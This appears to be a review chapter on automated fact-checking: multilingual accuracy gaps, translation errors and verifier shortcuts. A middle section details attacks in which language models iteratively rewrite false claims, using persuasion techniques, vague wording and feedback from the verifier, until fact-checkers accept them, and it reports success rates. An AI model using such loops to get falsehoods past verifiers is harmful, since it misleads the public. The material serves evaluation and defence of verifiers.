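*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of claims differing between languages. For the health part of the dataset, annotators wrote English claims about World Health Organization articles, and human translators put the claims and articles into ten African languages. The table shows accuracy when the model received the claim and the whole article. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would score 33%.

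| Language | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 80% |
| Amharic | 87% | 72% |
| Swahili | 85% | 74% |
| Yoruba | 82% | 45% |
| Twi | 79% | 44% |
| Wolof | 77% | 45% |
| Average of all ten African languages | 83% | 61% |

The average gap is 19 points for Gemma and 6 for GPT-5.2, though translation errors in the test could account for part of these gaps. The strongest models of late 2026 probably have an even smaller gap, but the test did not include them.

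In a second setting, the prompt included the whole article as before but also quoted the sentences that settled the claim. This raised Gemma's accuracy in English from 80% to 84% but lowered it in Amharic from 72% to 40%. Azime and colleagues found that quoting the evidence could make models more likely to answer "not enough evidence". These results are the clearest sign of the second cause, poor use of evidence, though the change of prompt may have mattered as much as the evidence itself.

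Prompts can create or hide a gap between languages. AfriqueQwen-14B, one of a family of models built for African languages, scored 33% without solved examples even in English. With three examples, it scored 92% in English and averaged 77% in the African languages. *Poly-FEVER* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an older test with GPT-3.5, in which revising the prompt alone raised accuracy on Arabic claims from 45% to 61% but lowered it on Tamil claims from 56% to 41%.

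Azime and colleagues also tested search. The best embedding model scored 0.63 in English and averaged 0.42 in the African languages, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking. Each language had its own complete set of the health articles, so the lower scores came from the search tools. When the collection mixed all the languages, these tools rarely found relevant articles in languages other than the claim's.

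Part of the search gap may come from how the researchers built the test. When the task was to pick the right sentences from a single article, plain keyword search scored 0.78 in English and 0.38 in the African languages, even though it isn't trained on any language. Annotators wrote the English claims from the English articles and probably reused their words, whereas the African-language claims and articles were translated separately and could have ended up with different words for the same thing.

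### Missing pages and different rating scales

In real use, the evidence often doesn't exist in the claim's language. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) describes a Czech version of FEVER that leaves out evidence from any Wikipedia article with no Czech counterpart. The paper's counts imply that this removed about 31% of the supported and refuted claims. FEVER's claims mostly concern popular pages, so the loss would probably be greater for obscure subjects. A verifier that could search in English would find many of the omitted articles, but it might then miss local facts that only Czech sources report.

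X-Fact, a dataset of 31,189 claims in 25 languages from fact-checking websites, shows the effect of different standards. It sorts the websites' ratings into seven labels, including "mostly false" and "partly true/misleading". The table gives the macro-F1 scores that Shcharbakova and colleagues reported for three verifiers fine-tuned on X-Fact.

| Verifier | Same languages and websites | Same languages, other websites | New languages |
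|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 42% | 16% | 17% |
| mT5 | 48% | 22% | 19% |
| XLM-R | 58% | 48% | 43% |

Changing the website hurt performance almost as much as changing the language. A new language also brings new websites, so much of the apparent language gap may come from differences in the sites' topics and rating habits. Rating habits vary a lot even between neighbouring countries. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), converting French and German ratings into common labels required separate sets of rules.

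General language models did far worse on X-Fact. The best of three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters reached only 17%, even after fine-tuning. A prompted model can't determine where a particular website draws the line between "mostly false" and "partly true", but a fine-tuned one should learn some of this. The low score may therefore point to a technical fault, and Shcharbakova and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet checked the outputs for parsing problems.

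Stronger models don't always do best in English. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested models on untranslated claims in five languages, drawn from Community Notes. With web search, Grok 4.3 reached a macro-F1 of 89% on Japanese political claims, 86% on English ones and 80% on Spanish ones. The Japanese claims were probably easier to check or had clearer notes, since Grok is unlikely to read Japanese better than English.

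### Translating the claim first

The simplest remedy is to translate a claim into English before judging it. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) reports the best-known early test, in which GPT-3.5 judged fact-checked claims in their original languages and in Google's English translation. The table shows F1 scores for five of the 13 languages other than English.

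| Language | No search, original | No search, translated | Search, original | Search, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 27% | 67% | 70% | 77% |
| Tamil | 52% | 68% | 35% | 63% |
| Chinese | 43% | 69% | 55% | 72% |
| Portuguese | 64% | 77% | 81% | 76% |
| Thai (69 claims) | 66% | 50% | 67% | 56% |

Translation raised F1 in 12 of the 13 languages without search and in 10 with it. Accuracy sometimes moved the other way, falling from 85% to 76% for Chinese claims with search. This can happen when most claims are false, because a model that nearly always answers "false" gets high accuracy but low F1.

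Poly-FEVER gives weaker evidence. It machine-translated English claims into ten languages and had models judge them from memory. On ten difficult topics, translating into English raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points for Amharic but changed it by −4 to +1 points for Tamil. The description doesn't make clear whether the claims or only the topics were translated into English. If the claims were, the test favoured translation, because translating them returned them to something close to their original English.

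Newer models seem to gain much less from translation. *ORBIT* (2026) prompted Gemma 4 to do its own translation of the material before judging claims that came with images. Accuracy changed by between −3 and +2 points for claims in English, Spanish and Russian, with evidence in nine languages. It fell most when the evidence was in English but the claim was not.

A rough calculation shows why the benefit shrinks. Let *t* be the share of claims whose meaning survives translation, and suppose the verifier gets all the others wrong. Translating first then helps only if

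t > (accuracy in the original language) ÷ (accuracy in English)

Given the AfrIFact results, *t* would have to exceed 56% for Gemma 3 27B on claims in Twi, which is a low threshold. For GPT-5.2, it would have to exceed 88% in Wolof and 96% in Swahili. The articles would also need translating, which could introduce more errors.

Such errors can occur in numbers. Suppose a Spanish politician says that the country's public debt is "1,6 billones de euros". A Spanish *billón* is a million million, so the correct English is "1.6 trillion euros". Translating it as the similar-looking "billion" makes the figure a thousand times too small. If the evidence gives the debt as 1.6 trillion, even a perfect verifier will label the claim "refuted", and it can't detect the mistake because it receives only the English translation.

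The usual scores for translation quality can miss this error, since only one word is wrong. *Translate-R1* (2026) checks machine translations by translating them back into the original language and asking a model whether the result means the same as the original. That would catch the error if the back-translation produced "1,6 mil millones", but not if the translator confused the same two words in both directions. A verifier that can read Spanish could also judge the original and the translation separately and flag any claim on which its verdicts differ.

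Mistranslation can also introduce errors into a dataset. *XFEVER* (2023) machine-translated FEVER claims and evidence into five languages and kept the English labels, so a mistranslated number could make a label wrong. It also used 600 professionally translated pairs to test whether the translation method affected accuracy. In *FactNet* (2026), a verifier trained on claims machine-translated into the target language scored 6 to 9 points lower on seven X-Fact languages than one trained only on claims in ten major languages.

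### Two languages in one sentence

Many people mix languages when they write online. For example, "Yeh vaccine bachchon ke liye safe nahi hai" ("This vaccine is not safe for children") is in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The Hindi words are transliterated from the Devanagari script into Latin letters. Transliterated Hindi has no fixed spelling, so the word for "not" may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi". A verifier that doesn't recognise the word could miss the negation and give the opposite verdict.

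There seem to be few tests of verifiers on claims that mix languages. *HiFACTMix* (2025) presents a system for checking political claims in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, and reports that it beat existing systems. That result doesn't show how much mixing the languages reduces accuracy, because measuring the reduction would require testing the same claims in plain Hindi and plain English.

The closest evidence comes from tests of factual questions, and it is mixed. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR*, asked nine open models the same questions in English, in Indian languages and in mixtures of the two. Accuracy was up to about 50 points lower in an Indian language than in English, but on mixed questions it came within about 5 points of English. The English words may help a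 model recall facts that it learned mainly from English text. However, Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, found that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave substantially more false answers in both Hindi and Hinglish than in English. The two studies may have mixed in different amounts of English, or put different words into English, which could explain the conflicting results.

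Mazumder and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they prompted the models themselves to convert a question into mixed language. A verifier could do the same with a claim, putting names and technical terms into English while keeping negations and numbers in the original language, but this would need testing on claims paired with evidence.

The closest comparison for transliteration is the misspellings in FACTEVAL, where Mistral 7B handled common phonetic spellings well but unusual characters badly. Transliterated Hindi is common on social media, so many of its spellings are probably in large models' training data. Transliteration may cause more trouble at the search stage, because a keyword search for "nahi" won't match a page that writes the word in Devanagari or spells it "nahin".

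## Language models as writers of adversarial claims

An attacker can have a language model reword a false claim until a verifier accepts it. Liu and colleagues trace the idea back to 2019, when one team used GPT-2 to write deceptive claims that blended facts from several sources. Newer models can restructure a whole sentence while keeping it fluent, and they can try again if the first version fails.

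### How the loop works

Most of these attacks have the same steps:

1. A language model, the generator, rewrites a claim.
2. The verifier judges the new version.
3. A validity check decides whether the new version still makes the original claim.
4. If the verdict is still correct or the rewrite is invalid, the generator tries again, up to a set limit.

If y is the correct verdict on a claim c, a rewrite c′ counts as a success only if

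V(c′, E) ≠ y and valid(c, c′) = 1

where V is again the verdict and E the evidence. Without the second condition, the easiest way to change a verdict is to change the claim. If the generator corrects the wrong date in a false claim, the verifier will rightly call the result supported, and a careless test would record a successful attack.

The number of tries also matters. If each valid rewrite has an independent chance q of fooling the verifier, the chance that at least one of k rewrites does is

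1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A generator that succeeds only 5% of the time would therefore fool the verifier on 40% of claims within ten tries.

### Persuasive wording

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues tested whether propaganda rhetoric misleads verifiers. They had Qwen2.5 7B rewrite claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS using one persuasion technique at a time, such as slogans, appeals to patriotism or deliberately vague wording. One false claim was that Drake's "One Dance" was his first number one single in 34 countries. The rewrite added that everyone was celebrating this. Wikipedia gives the number as 15, which refutes both versions.

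The verifiers were RoBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all fine-tuned on these datasets, and they could answer only "true" or "false". The table shows their accuracy with gold evidence. The last column gives the result when the attacker knows the right answer, sees the verifier's probabilities and picks the most damaging of 15 rewrites.

| Verifier and dataset | Original | Neutral paraphrase | Synonyms | Random persuasive rewrite | Worst of 15 |
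|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVER | 90.3% | 86.7% | 81.5% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B, FEVER | 91.4% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 83.8% | 82.1% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

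A random persuasive rewrite lowered each verifier's score by 13 to 14 points, averaged over both datasets and over the settings with and without evidence. A neutral paraphrase by the same generator lowered scores by less than 4 points with gold evidence, so rewording alone does not explain the loss. Using Llama 3 8B as the generator gave almost the same result.

Persuasion also lowered the scores of a prompted Llama 3 8B, from 89.3% to 77.1% on FEVER and from 78.2% to 69.1% on FEVEROUS, so fine-tuning isn't the explanation either. But simpler edits and paraphrases alone lowered its FEVER score to between 81% and 86%, so persuasion added less to the drop than it did for fine-tuned models.

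The rewrites caused errors mostly on true claims, at least for RoBERTa, the only verifier with a published breakdown. With gold evidence, a random rewrite made it reject 39% of the true FEVER claims it had judged correctly and accept 7% of the false ones. On FEVEROUS, the figures were 45% and 4%. True claims therefore account for roughly 85% of the new errors on FEVER and 93% on FEVEROUS.

The limited choice of verdicts probably contributed to this. A page that confirms a song's chart position doesn't show that everyone is celebrating it, and a verifier that can't answer "not enough evidence" may answer "false" instead. These errors don't help people who spread false claims, but they could lead a verifier to flag true statements as false when honest people write emphatically.

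Vague wording was the best technique for getting false claims accepted, working on 38% of the false FEVER claims and 15% of the false FEVEROUS ones. Pointless repetition came next on FEVER, at 25%. Eight of the 15 techniques succeeded less than 5% of the time on both datasets, and most of those eight attack the speaker or change the subject.

Vague wording also makes evidence harder to find, because it removes the names and numbers that identify the right page. On FEVER, vague wording lowered the share of gold evidence in the top five results by 53 points for keyword search and 42 points for an embedding model. The average persuasive rewrite lowered that share by 17 and 8 points, respectively.

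The collapse under the worst of 15 rewrites looks dramatic, but much of it comes from the number of tries. If the techniques worked independently, the chance that at least one fools the verifier would be

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q₁₅)

where each q is one technique's success rate. For RoBERTa and false FEVER claims, this comes to 74%, and the actual figure was 76%. For FEVEROUS, the formula gives 57%, and the actual figure was 43%. The neutral paraphraser had only one try per claim, so the fair comparison is with a single persuasive rewrite. The worst of 15 paraphrases would also do more damage than one.

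### Attacks guided by the verifier's answers

An attacker on a real system would rarely see probabilities. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) let the attacker see only whether the system answered "true" or "false" and allowed at most ten tries. GPT-4o rewrote 500 political claims that the website PolitiFact had checked. After each failure, a second GPT-4o agent used the verdict and the validity checks to revise the first agent's instructions.

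The table shows each system's accuracy on the original claims, followed by attack success rates. The column for older methods, which change single words or characters, gives the best result from four of them.

| System | Accuracy before | Older methods | Rewrites, fixed instructions | Rewrites, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 86% | 1% | 15% | 20% |
| Google search with GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 2% | 36% | 40% |
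| Google search with Qwen2-VL 72B | 71% | 4% | 20% | 30% |
| ClaimBuster | 61% | 27% | 95% | 97% |

The published average for the full attack, 47%, depends heavily on ClaimBuster, one of the earliest automated fact-checkers. Its answers also counted as wrong whenever it reported too little information. The average for the three systems built on language models is 30%.

Most of the success against Perplexity did not depend on feedback. Repeated rewriting with fixed instructions succeeded on 15% of claims, and using feedback to revise the instructions raised this to 20%. Because live search results vary, some verdicts might have changed even without the rewriting. The older methods' near-zero success rates suggest that this was uncommon, although those methods may have used fewer of their ten tries.

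These rates don't prove that word and character edits are harmless to such systems. The older methods chose their edits using a RoBERTa model as a stand-in for the target system, and the edited text had to pass the same checks for meaning and readability as the rewrites. Heavily garbled text like FACTEVAL's would probably fail those checks.

Unlike the persuasion test, this one mainly measured whether false claims could pass as true, which is the error someone spreading falsehoods would want. About 85% of the claims in the dataset are false, and the three language-model systems judged few of the true ones correctly even before the attack, so most of the successful attacks must have involved false claims.

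The validity check combined two measures of similarity with two judgments by GPT-4o. Bethany and colleagues set the thresholds using 200 pairs that people had judged, so that the check accepted none that people had rejected. This is a stricter standard than in many such studies, though a fresh sample would have been a better test. They also found that simplifying a claim's wording before checking it reduced the attack's effectiveness by up to 65%.

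### Attacking through a stand-in

An attacker can also develop rewrites on one system and use them on another. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GPT-4o with web search in place of the target fact-checker. The generator, also GPT-4o, rewrote claims to make them harder to search for, harder to reason about, or dependent on more steps. After each attempt, other parts of the attack system compared the new verdict and explanation with the originals, checked the claim's meaning, and chose whether to refine the approach or switch to another. This continued for up to ten rounds.

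The researchers then tried the rewritten claims on three fact-checking systems from 2023 and 2024 that search the web. The 1,642 claims were almost evenly split between true and false, so guessing would score about 50%. For comparison, they tested four of FACTEVAL's character-level and phonetic edits.

| System | Original claims | Character and phonetic edits | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
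| GPT-4o with search (stand-in) | 90.5% | not tested | 57.4% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6–73.1% | 53.7% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1–73.4% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2–59.7% | 51.1% |

The rewrites left DEFAME and LEMMA performing close to chance, even though the attacker developed the rewrites without querying either system. HiSS, the question-by-question method, held up best. Ou and colleagues don't name the language model inside each system, so the results are weak evidence of how the same designs would perform with a current model.

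The test also lacks a neutral paraphrase, which the persuasion study used to measure how much damage came from rewording itself. Ordinary rewording alone might have disrupted the search here, and the character edits don't show by how much.

The results are also harder to interpret because, as Ou and colleagues note, the stand-in can often find a published fact-check that contains the original claim and its verdict. Some of its 90.5% accuracy therefore comes from finding the verdict, and some of the fall in accuracy may come from rewrites that made the fact-check harder to find. Hiding the fact-check in this way would help someone repeating an old falsehood, but it would make no difference for a new claim that nobody has checked.

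Systems seem to differ in whether they lose more correct verdicts on true claims or on false ones. The losses can be roughly estimated for two systems from their published precision and recall, assuming that "positive" claims are the true ones. The stand-in lost about 370 correct verdicts on true claims and 170 on false ones, while HiSS lost about 90 and 160, respectively.

It is harder to judge whether the rewrites kept the meaning of the original claims. While developing the rewrites, the system required each one to have a high similarity score with the original, and each version to follow from the other. For the final count, the researchers lowered the similarity threshold and required only that the two versions not contradict each other, with people checking the borderline cases. A vaguer version of a claim doesn't contradict the original, so the result depended heavily on these human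 checks, and the paper doesn't report how many rewrites the checkers rejected.

Using the check on meaning in the development stage raised the share of claims with valid successes from 23.1% to 36.6%. It barely affected how often the verdict changed, which was on 43.3% of claims without the check and 42.1% with it. Without the check, nearly half of the changed verdicts came from rewrites that no longer met the standard for meaning.

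### Rewrites that no longer make the claim

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, measured this problem directly. GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B each rewrote 400 refuted FEVER claims in five ways, without any feedback from the verifiers, which were fine-tuned versions of Gemma 7B and BERT. An automatic check then split each original claim into atomic facts, including details such as dates, places and quantities, and tested whether the rewrite still implied every one of them. If the original contains the facts a₁ to aₘ, the validity score is

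H(c, c′) = Pres(a₁, c′) × Pres(a₂, c′) × … × Pres(aₘ, c′)

where Pres is 1 if the rewrite preserves the fact and 0 if it doesn't. One lost fact makes the whole score zero. The adjusted measure is

validity-aware attack success rate = (successful rewrites with H = 1) ÷ (claims judged correctly before the rewrite)

One of the false claims was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The evidence gives the year as 2007. Mistral's rewrite changed the year to 2007 and added that some insiders dated the filming to 2005. GPT-4.1 wrote that insider reports pointed to an American production made in 2010. Both rewrites fooled the verifier. If the check splits the original into "it is an American film" and "it was made in 2010", then

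Mistral 7B: H = 1 × 0 = 0

GPT-4.1: H = 1 × 1 = 1

If these were the only two attacks, the ordinary success rate would be 100% and the validity-aware rate 50%.

Even the rewrite that passes is debatable, because it attributes the date to insiders. A film's real release year doesn't refute the claim that insiders reported a different one, so a verifier could reasonably find the evidence insufficient.

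The table compares the two rates for every combination.

| Type of rewrite | Generator | Gemma 7B, all successes | Gemma 7B, valid | BERT, all successes | BERT, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | GPT-4.1 | 17.1% | 2.4% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| Conversational wording | Mistral 7B | 40.5% | 4.8% | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| More complex claim | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| More complex claim | Mistral 7B | 68.3% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 15.1% |
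| Facts mixed together | GPT-4.1 | 16.5% | 8.3% | 31.1% | 13.3% |
| Facts mixed together | Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 4.3% | 58.6% | 14.2% |
| Details removed or weakened | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Details removed or weakened | Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 0.3% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| Unsupported details added | GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Unsupported details added | Mistral 7B | 41.9% | 6.7% | 39.0% | 12.7% |

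When Mistral removed or weakened details, it fooled Gemma on 294 of 375 claims, but only one of those rewrites was valid. In most of the others, it had presumably dropped the detail that made the claim false. No method had a valid success rate above 9% against Gemma. Mistral had a higher ordinary success rate than GPT-4.1 in all ten comparisons, but GPT-4.1 had the higher valid success rate in five of them.

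BERT had the largest real weakness. GPT-4.1's more complex claims validly fooled it 52% of the time, but fooled Gemma only 7%. Both verifiers were trained on the same dataset, so Gemma, the larger model, seems more robust to this kind of rewriting, although the two differ in more than size.

Similarity scores would not have exposed the invalid rewrites, because changing one year or dropping one qualifier barely affects the similarity of two sentences. When GPT-4.1 removed or weakened details, requiring a moderate similarity to the original lowered the success rate against Gemma only from 41.1% to 40.3%, even though the valid rate was 2.1%.

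The automatic check makes mistakes too. In an audit of 400 pairs, it accepted 210 rewrites, 40 of which people considered invalid. It rejected only 10 of the 180 that people considered valid. The validity-aware rates may therefore still be somewhat too high. People judged fewer than half of the sampled rewrites valid, which also shows how hard the task is for the generators.

A small follow-up test supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 restored the lost or altered facts in 40 invalid rewrites that had fooled a verifier. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still fooled the verifier, BERT in seven cases and Gemma in two.

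### The persuasion results under a stricter standard

Leite and colleagues used a looser definition of validity, which required only that a rewrite preserve the correct verdict. An annotator judged 30 rewrites per technique against the evidence, and the researchers kept the 15 techniques that preserved the verdict in more than 80% of cases. Of the 450 rewrites for those techniques, 406 preserved the verdict, 37 could no longer be verified and 7 reversed the verdict.

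After a single random rewrite, RoBERTa failed on roughly 23% of the FEVER claims it had first judged correctly. An error rate of about 10% in the rewrites would explain less than half of those failures, even if every invalid rewrite had fooled the model.

The worst-of-15 result is much less secure. If the techniques fail independently at the rates in the sample, all 15 rewrites would be valid for only about 21% of claims. The other four in five or so would have at least one invalid rewrite, and an attacker who picks the most damaging version would tend to pick an invalid one. This is especially likely for true claims, because a verifier with only two options will often call an unverifiable version "false". The annotator judged a general sample, so the share of invalid rewrites among those the attacker would have selected is unknown.

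The two definitions also differ most on vague wording. One false claim said that a plover's eggs take 50 days to incubate, and the rewrite changed this to about a month and a half. The evidence gives about 30 days, which refutes both versions. Leite and colleagues therefore count the rewrite as valid, but Cen and colleagues' check would probably reject it because the original figure is gone.

Both standards are useful. The verifier was wrong to accept the vague version, but the attacker hasn't got the original claim past it, and a vaguer falsehood may be less useful for misleading people.

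Errors in the datasets add to the uncertainty. In one published example of a successful attack, the original claim is that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. The dataset labels this claim false, but the quoted evidence matches it. The persuasive version led the verifier to the correct answer, "true".

### Generated claims as training data

Developers can use the same techniques to train verifiers. *CrossAug*, a method from 2021, generated contradictory versions of existing claims and altered the evidence to match, so that the training data would pair similar wording with different verdicts. MiniCheck, the fine-tuned verifier from 2024, was trained partly on examples written with GPT-4.

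*AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) controls the changes more closely. GPT-4o converts a claim into a graph of its meaning, with links showing, for example, who did what to whom. It makes one specified change to the graph, such as adding a negation or a background event, and turns the result back into a sentence. It then checks whether the new claim agrees with or contradicts the original, as intended.

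The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on altered claims before training, after training on ordinary claims from FEVER 2.0, and after training on both ordinary and generated claims. The first four rows use a test set that people corrected by hand. The last row uses automatically altered versions of claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset not used in training.

| Test claims | No training | Ordinary claims | Ordinary and generated claims |
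|---|---|---|---|
| All types of change (200 claims) | 76–77% | 79% | 86% |
| Negation added (17) | 65% | 82% | 94% |
| Negation by degree, such as "barely" (20) | 70% | 55% | 80% |
| Doubt that reverses the verdict (20) | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Altered AVeriTeC claims | 61% | 62% | 67% |

Ordinary training made the model worse at negations such as "barely", but adding the generated claims raised its accuracy on them above its level before training. Llama 3.1 8B gained less overall, from 75% with ordinary training to 78% with the generated claims added. But the 200 test claims come from only 20 originals, and in the rows with 20 claims, one answer changes the score by 5 points. On unaltered FEVER 2.0 claims, the published results for GPT-4o-mini range from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 3. That test had at most 80 claims, so neither difference means much.

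Label quality is a bigger concern. People agreed with 23 of 24 labels for changes meant to preserve the verdict, but with only 13 of 33 for changes meant to reverse it. Dhole and colleagues therefore corrected the main test set, but the training claims passed only the automatic check.

One of the published examples shows how such labels could teach a model a new shortcut. The original claim gives a screenwriter's date of birth as 14 August 1864. The altered version says the general public doubts this, and the method treats the change as reversing the verdict. But a biography can't establish what the public doubts, so the better verdict is "not enough evidence". A model trained on many such claims could learn that "doubts that" reverses the label, and then score higher on a test built with the same kind of change without using the evidence any better. The higher score on altered AVeriTeC claims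 doesn't rule this out, because the same methods produced both the training claims and the test claims.

*SynClaimEval* (2025) produced better labels for its generated claims, which were about long documents such as medical papers, government reports and meeting transcripts. Three annotators compared the claims with their sources and agreed with 97% to 99% of the labels. The training sets contained equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so a verifier couldn't do well by favouring one answer.

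Correct labels and an equal split still don't prevent shortcuts. Suppose a generator uses the word "reportedly" in 30% of the false claims it writes and 5% of the true ones. In a set with equal numbers of each, the chance that a claim with this word is false is

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%

A model could learn to reject claims because they contain the word "reportedly", even if every training label is correct. Similarly, a small verifier trained on altered numbers learned to reject any claim that contained hidden digits.

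One remedy is to pair the same claim with different evidence, so that a model can't infer the verdict from the claim's wording. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), which builds adversarial legal claims from real appeal court decisions, describes related work in which medical researchers split source documents into atomic facts and built tables matching claims to evidence. This significantly improved medical verifiers. If such a table includes both evidence that supports a claim and evidence that doesn't, a model has to read the evidence to tell the cases apart.

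Reusing successful attacks as training data is also risky. Ou and colleagues suggest training verifiers on pairs of original and rewritten claims, but they did not test this. If a developer gave each rewrite the original's label without checking that it still applied, many labels would be wrong. For example, Mistral's version of the *Reign Over Me* claim would be labelled "refuted" even though it gives the correct year.

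## Answering from wording or memory instead of evidence

A verifier can return the right verdict without using the evidence. Fine-tuned verifiers could often predict the verdict from a claim's wording, because phrases like "did not" appeared mostly in FEVER's refuted claims. A large language model may also have memorized whether the claim is true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the two shortcuts have similar effects, but the first comes from patterns in a labelled dataset and the second from the general text used in pre-training.

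### One claim in four tests

Researchers mainly detect these shortcuts by hiding the evidence, pairing a claim and its opposite with evidence for each, swapping a sentence for a nearly identical one, or supplying evidence that contradicts what the model learned in training.

The two shortcuts give different answers for the claim "Phillip D'Antoni did not direct Bullitt". The claim is true, so a model that remembers the film's credits would answer "supported". A verifier that took "not" as a sign of falsehood would answer "refuted". In the table, this second verifier is assumed to answer "supported" when a claim contains no negation.

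| Test | Claim | Evidence | Correct verdict | From wording | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden evidence | D'Antoni did not direct it | None | not enough evidence | refuted | supported |
| Symmetric set | D'Antoni did not direct it | Yates directed it | supported | refuted | supported |
| Symmetric set | D'Antoni did not direct it | D'Antoni directed it (invented) | refuted | refuted | supported |
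| Symmetric set | D'Antoni directed it | Yates directed it | refuted | supported | refuted |
| Symmetric set | D'Antoni directed it | D'Antoni directed it (invented) | supported | supported | refuted |
| VitaminC | D'Antoni did not direct it | A sentence naming Yates, then the same sentence naming D'Antoni | supported, then refuted | refuted twice | supported twice |
| Contradicted memory | D'Antoni did not direct it | A detailed article saying that D'Antoni directed it | refuted | refuted | supported |

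Each shortcut gives the right answer on two of the four symmetric pairs, but on a different two. A score of 50% therefore doesn't show which shortcut a model used, but its individual answers do, because a model answering from memory is wrong only on the invented evidence. The last test detects only the memory shortcut, and a model answering from wording passes it on this claim by luck.

### Fine-tuned verifiers on the first three tests

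*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a RoBERTa model trained only on FEVER's supported and refuted claims was right 79.1% of the time with the evidence hidden and 92.2% of the time with it shown. Memory probably contributed little to such results. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues trained an older kind of network on claims alone to choose among three verdicts. It scored 57.3% with word vectors that carry some general knowledge and 54.1% with random ones.

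To build the symmetric set, the same team took 239 claims with their evidence and wrote a contrary version of each claim and each piece of evidence. For "Tim Roth is an English actor", both new sentences call him American. Combining the old and new sentences gives four pairs per claim, or 956 in all. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.3% on the new pairs. The accuracy of NSMN, the leading system in the first FEVER competition, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

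NSMN was still using the evidence to some extent. The researchers had chosen only original pairs that it judged correctly, so verdicts based on the claim alone would have been right on just one of the three new pairs for each claim, or 33%. Its published score of 58.7% is well above that, assuming the score covers those three pairs.

A verifier can also get pairs in the symmetric set right by matching words. For example, one that checked only whether "English" or "American" appeared in both sentences would get all four Tim Roth pairs right.

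The VitaminC dataset makes it harder to answer from wording or memory by pairing Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) had annotators write claims that one version supports and the other refutes, and avoid copying figures from the sentences where possible. When an edit raised the Prius family's sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, for example, the claims said that Toyota had sold fewer or more than 5 million. The dataset also includes invented edits to FEVER's evidence.

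The table shows how often a verifier changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when the evidence changed to contradict the original.

| Model | Trained on FEVER | Trained on FEVER and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 56% | 86% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 65% | 91% |

Using the larger model added 9 points, while including VitaminC in the smaller model's training added 30. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell by less than a point. In a small trial, GPT-3 prompted with a few examples was also much less sensitive to the evidence than the models trained on VitaminC.

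Qwen3 8B, a more recent model that was prompted without any training on the task, did far better. It got both verdicts right on 84% of VitaminC's numerical pairs, and the error rates that Aarnes and Setty report imply that its verdict stayed the same in only about 14%. That rate can't be compared directly with ALBERT's because the claims and the possible verdicts were different. Both versions of each sentence had also appeared on Wikipedia, so the evidence may not have contradicted anything the model firmly remembered.

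### Accepting a conclusion because it is a known fact

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether memory affects models' judgments about what follows from a text. They first asked LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B whether each conclusion was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, so that the conclusion no longer followed. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't.

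GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 41% of the conclusions it considered true and 19% of the others, so the error was 2.2 times as likely for remembered facts. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. About 10% of the random premises happened to imply the conclusion, which probably explains only a small part of the difference. When GPT-3.5 was told to ignore whether the statements were true, its two rates fell to 39% and 18%, leaving the ratio unchanged.

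Names seem to trigger these memories. GPT-3.5 accepted 92% of valid inferences with the original names, 76% with placeholders such as "location X", and 55% with other common names. The substitutions didn't change the logic. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", just as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples" implies "Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples".

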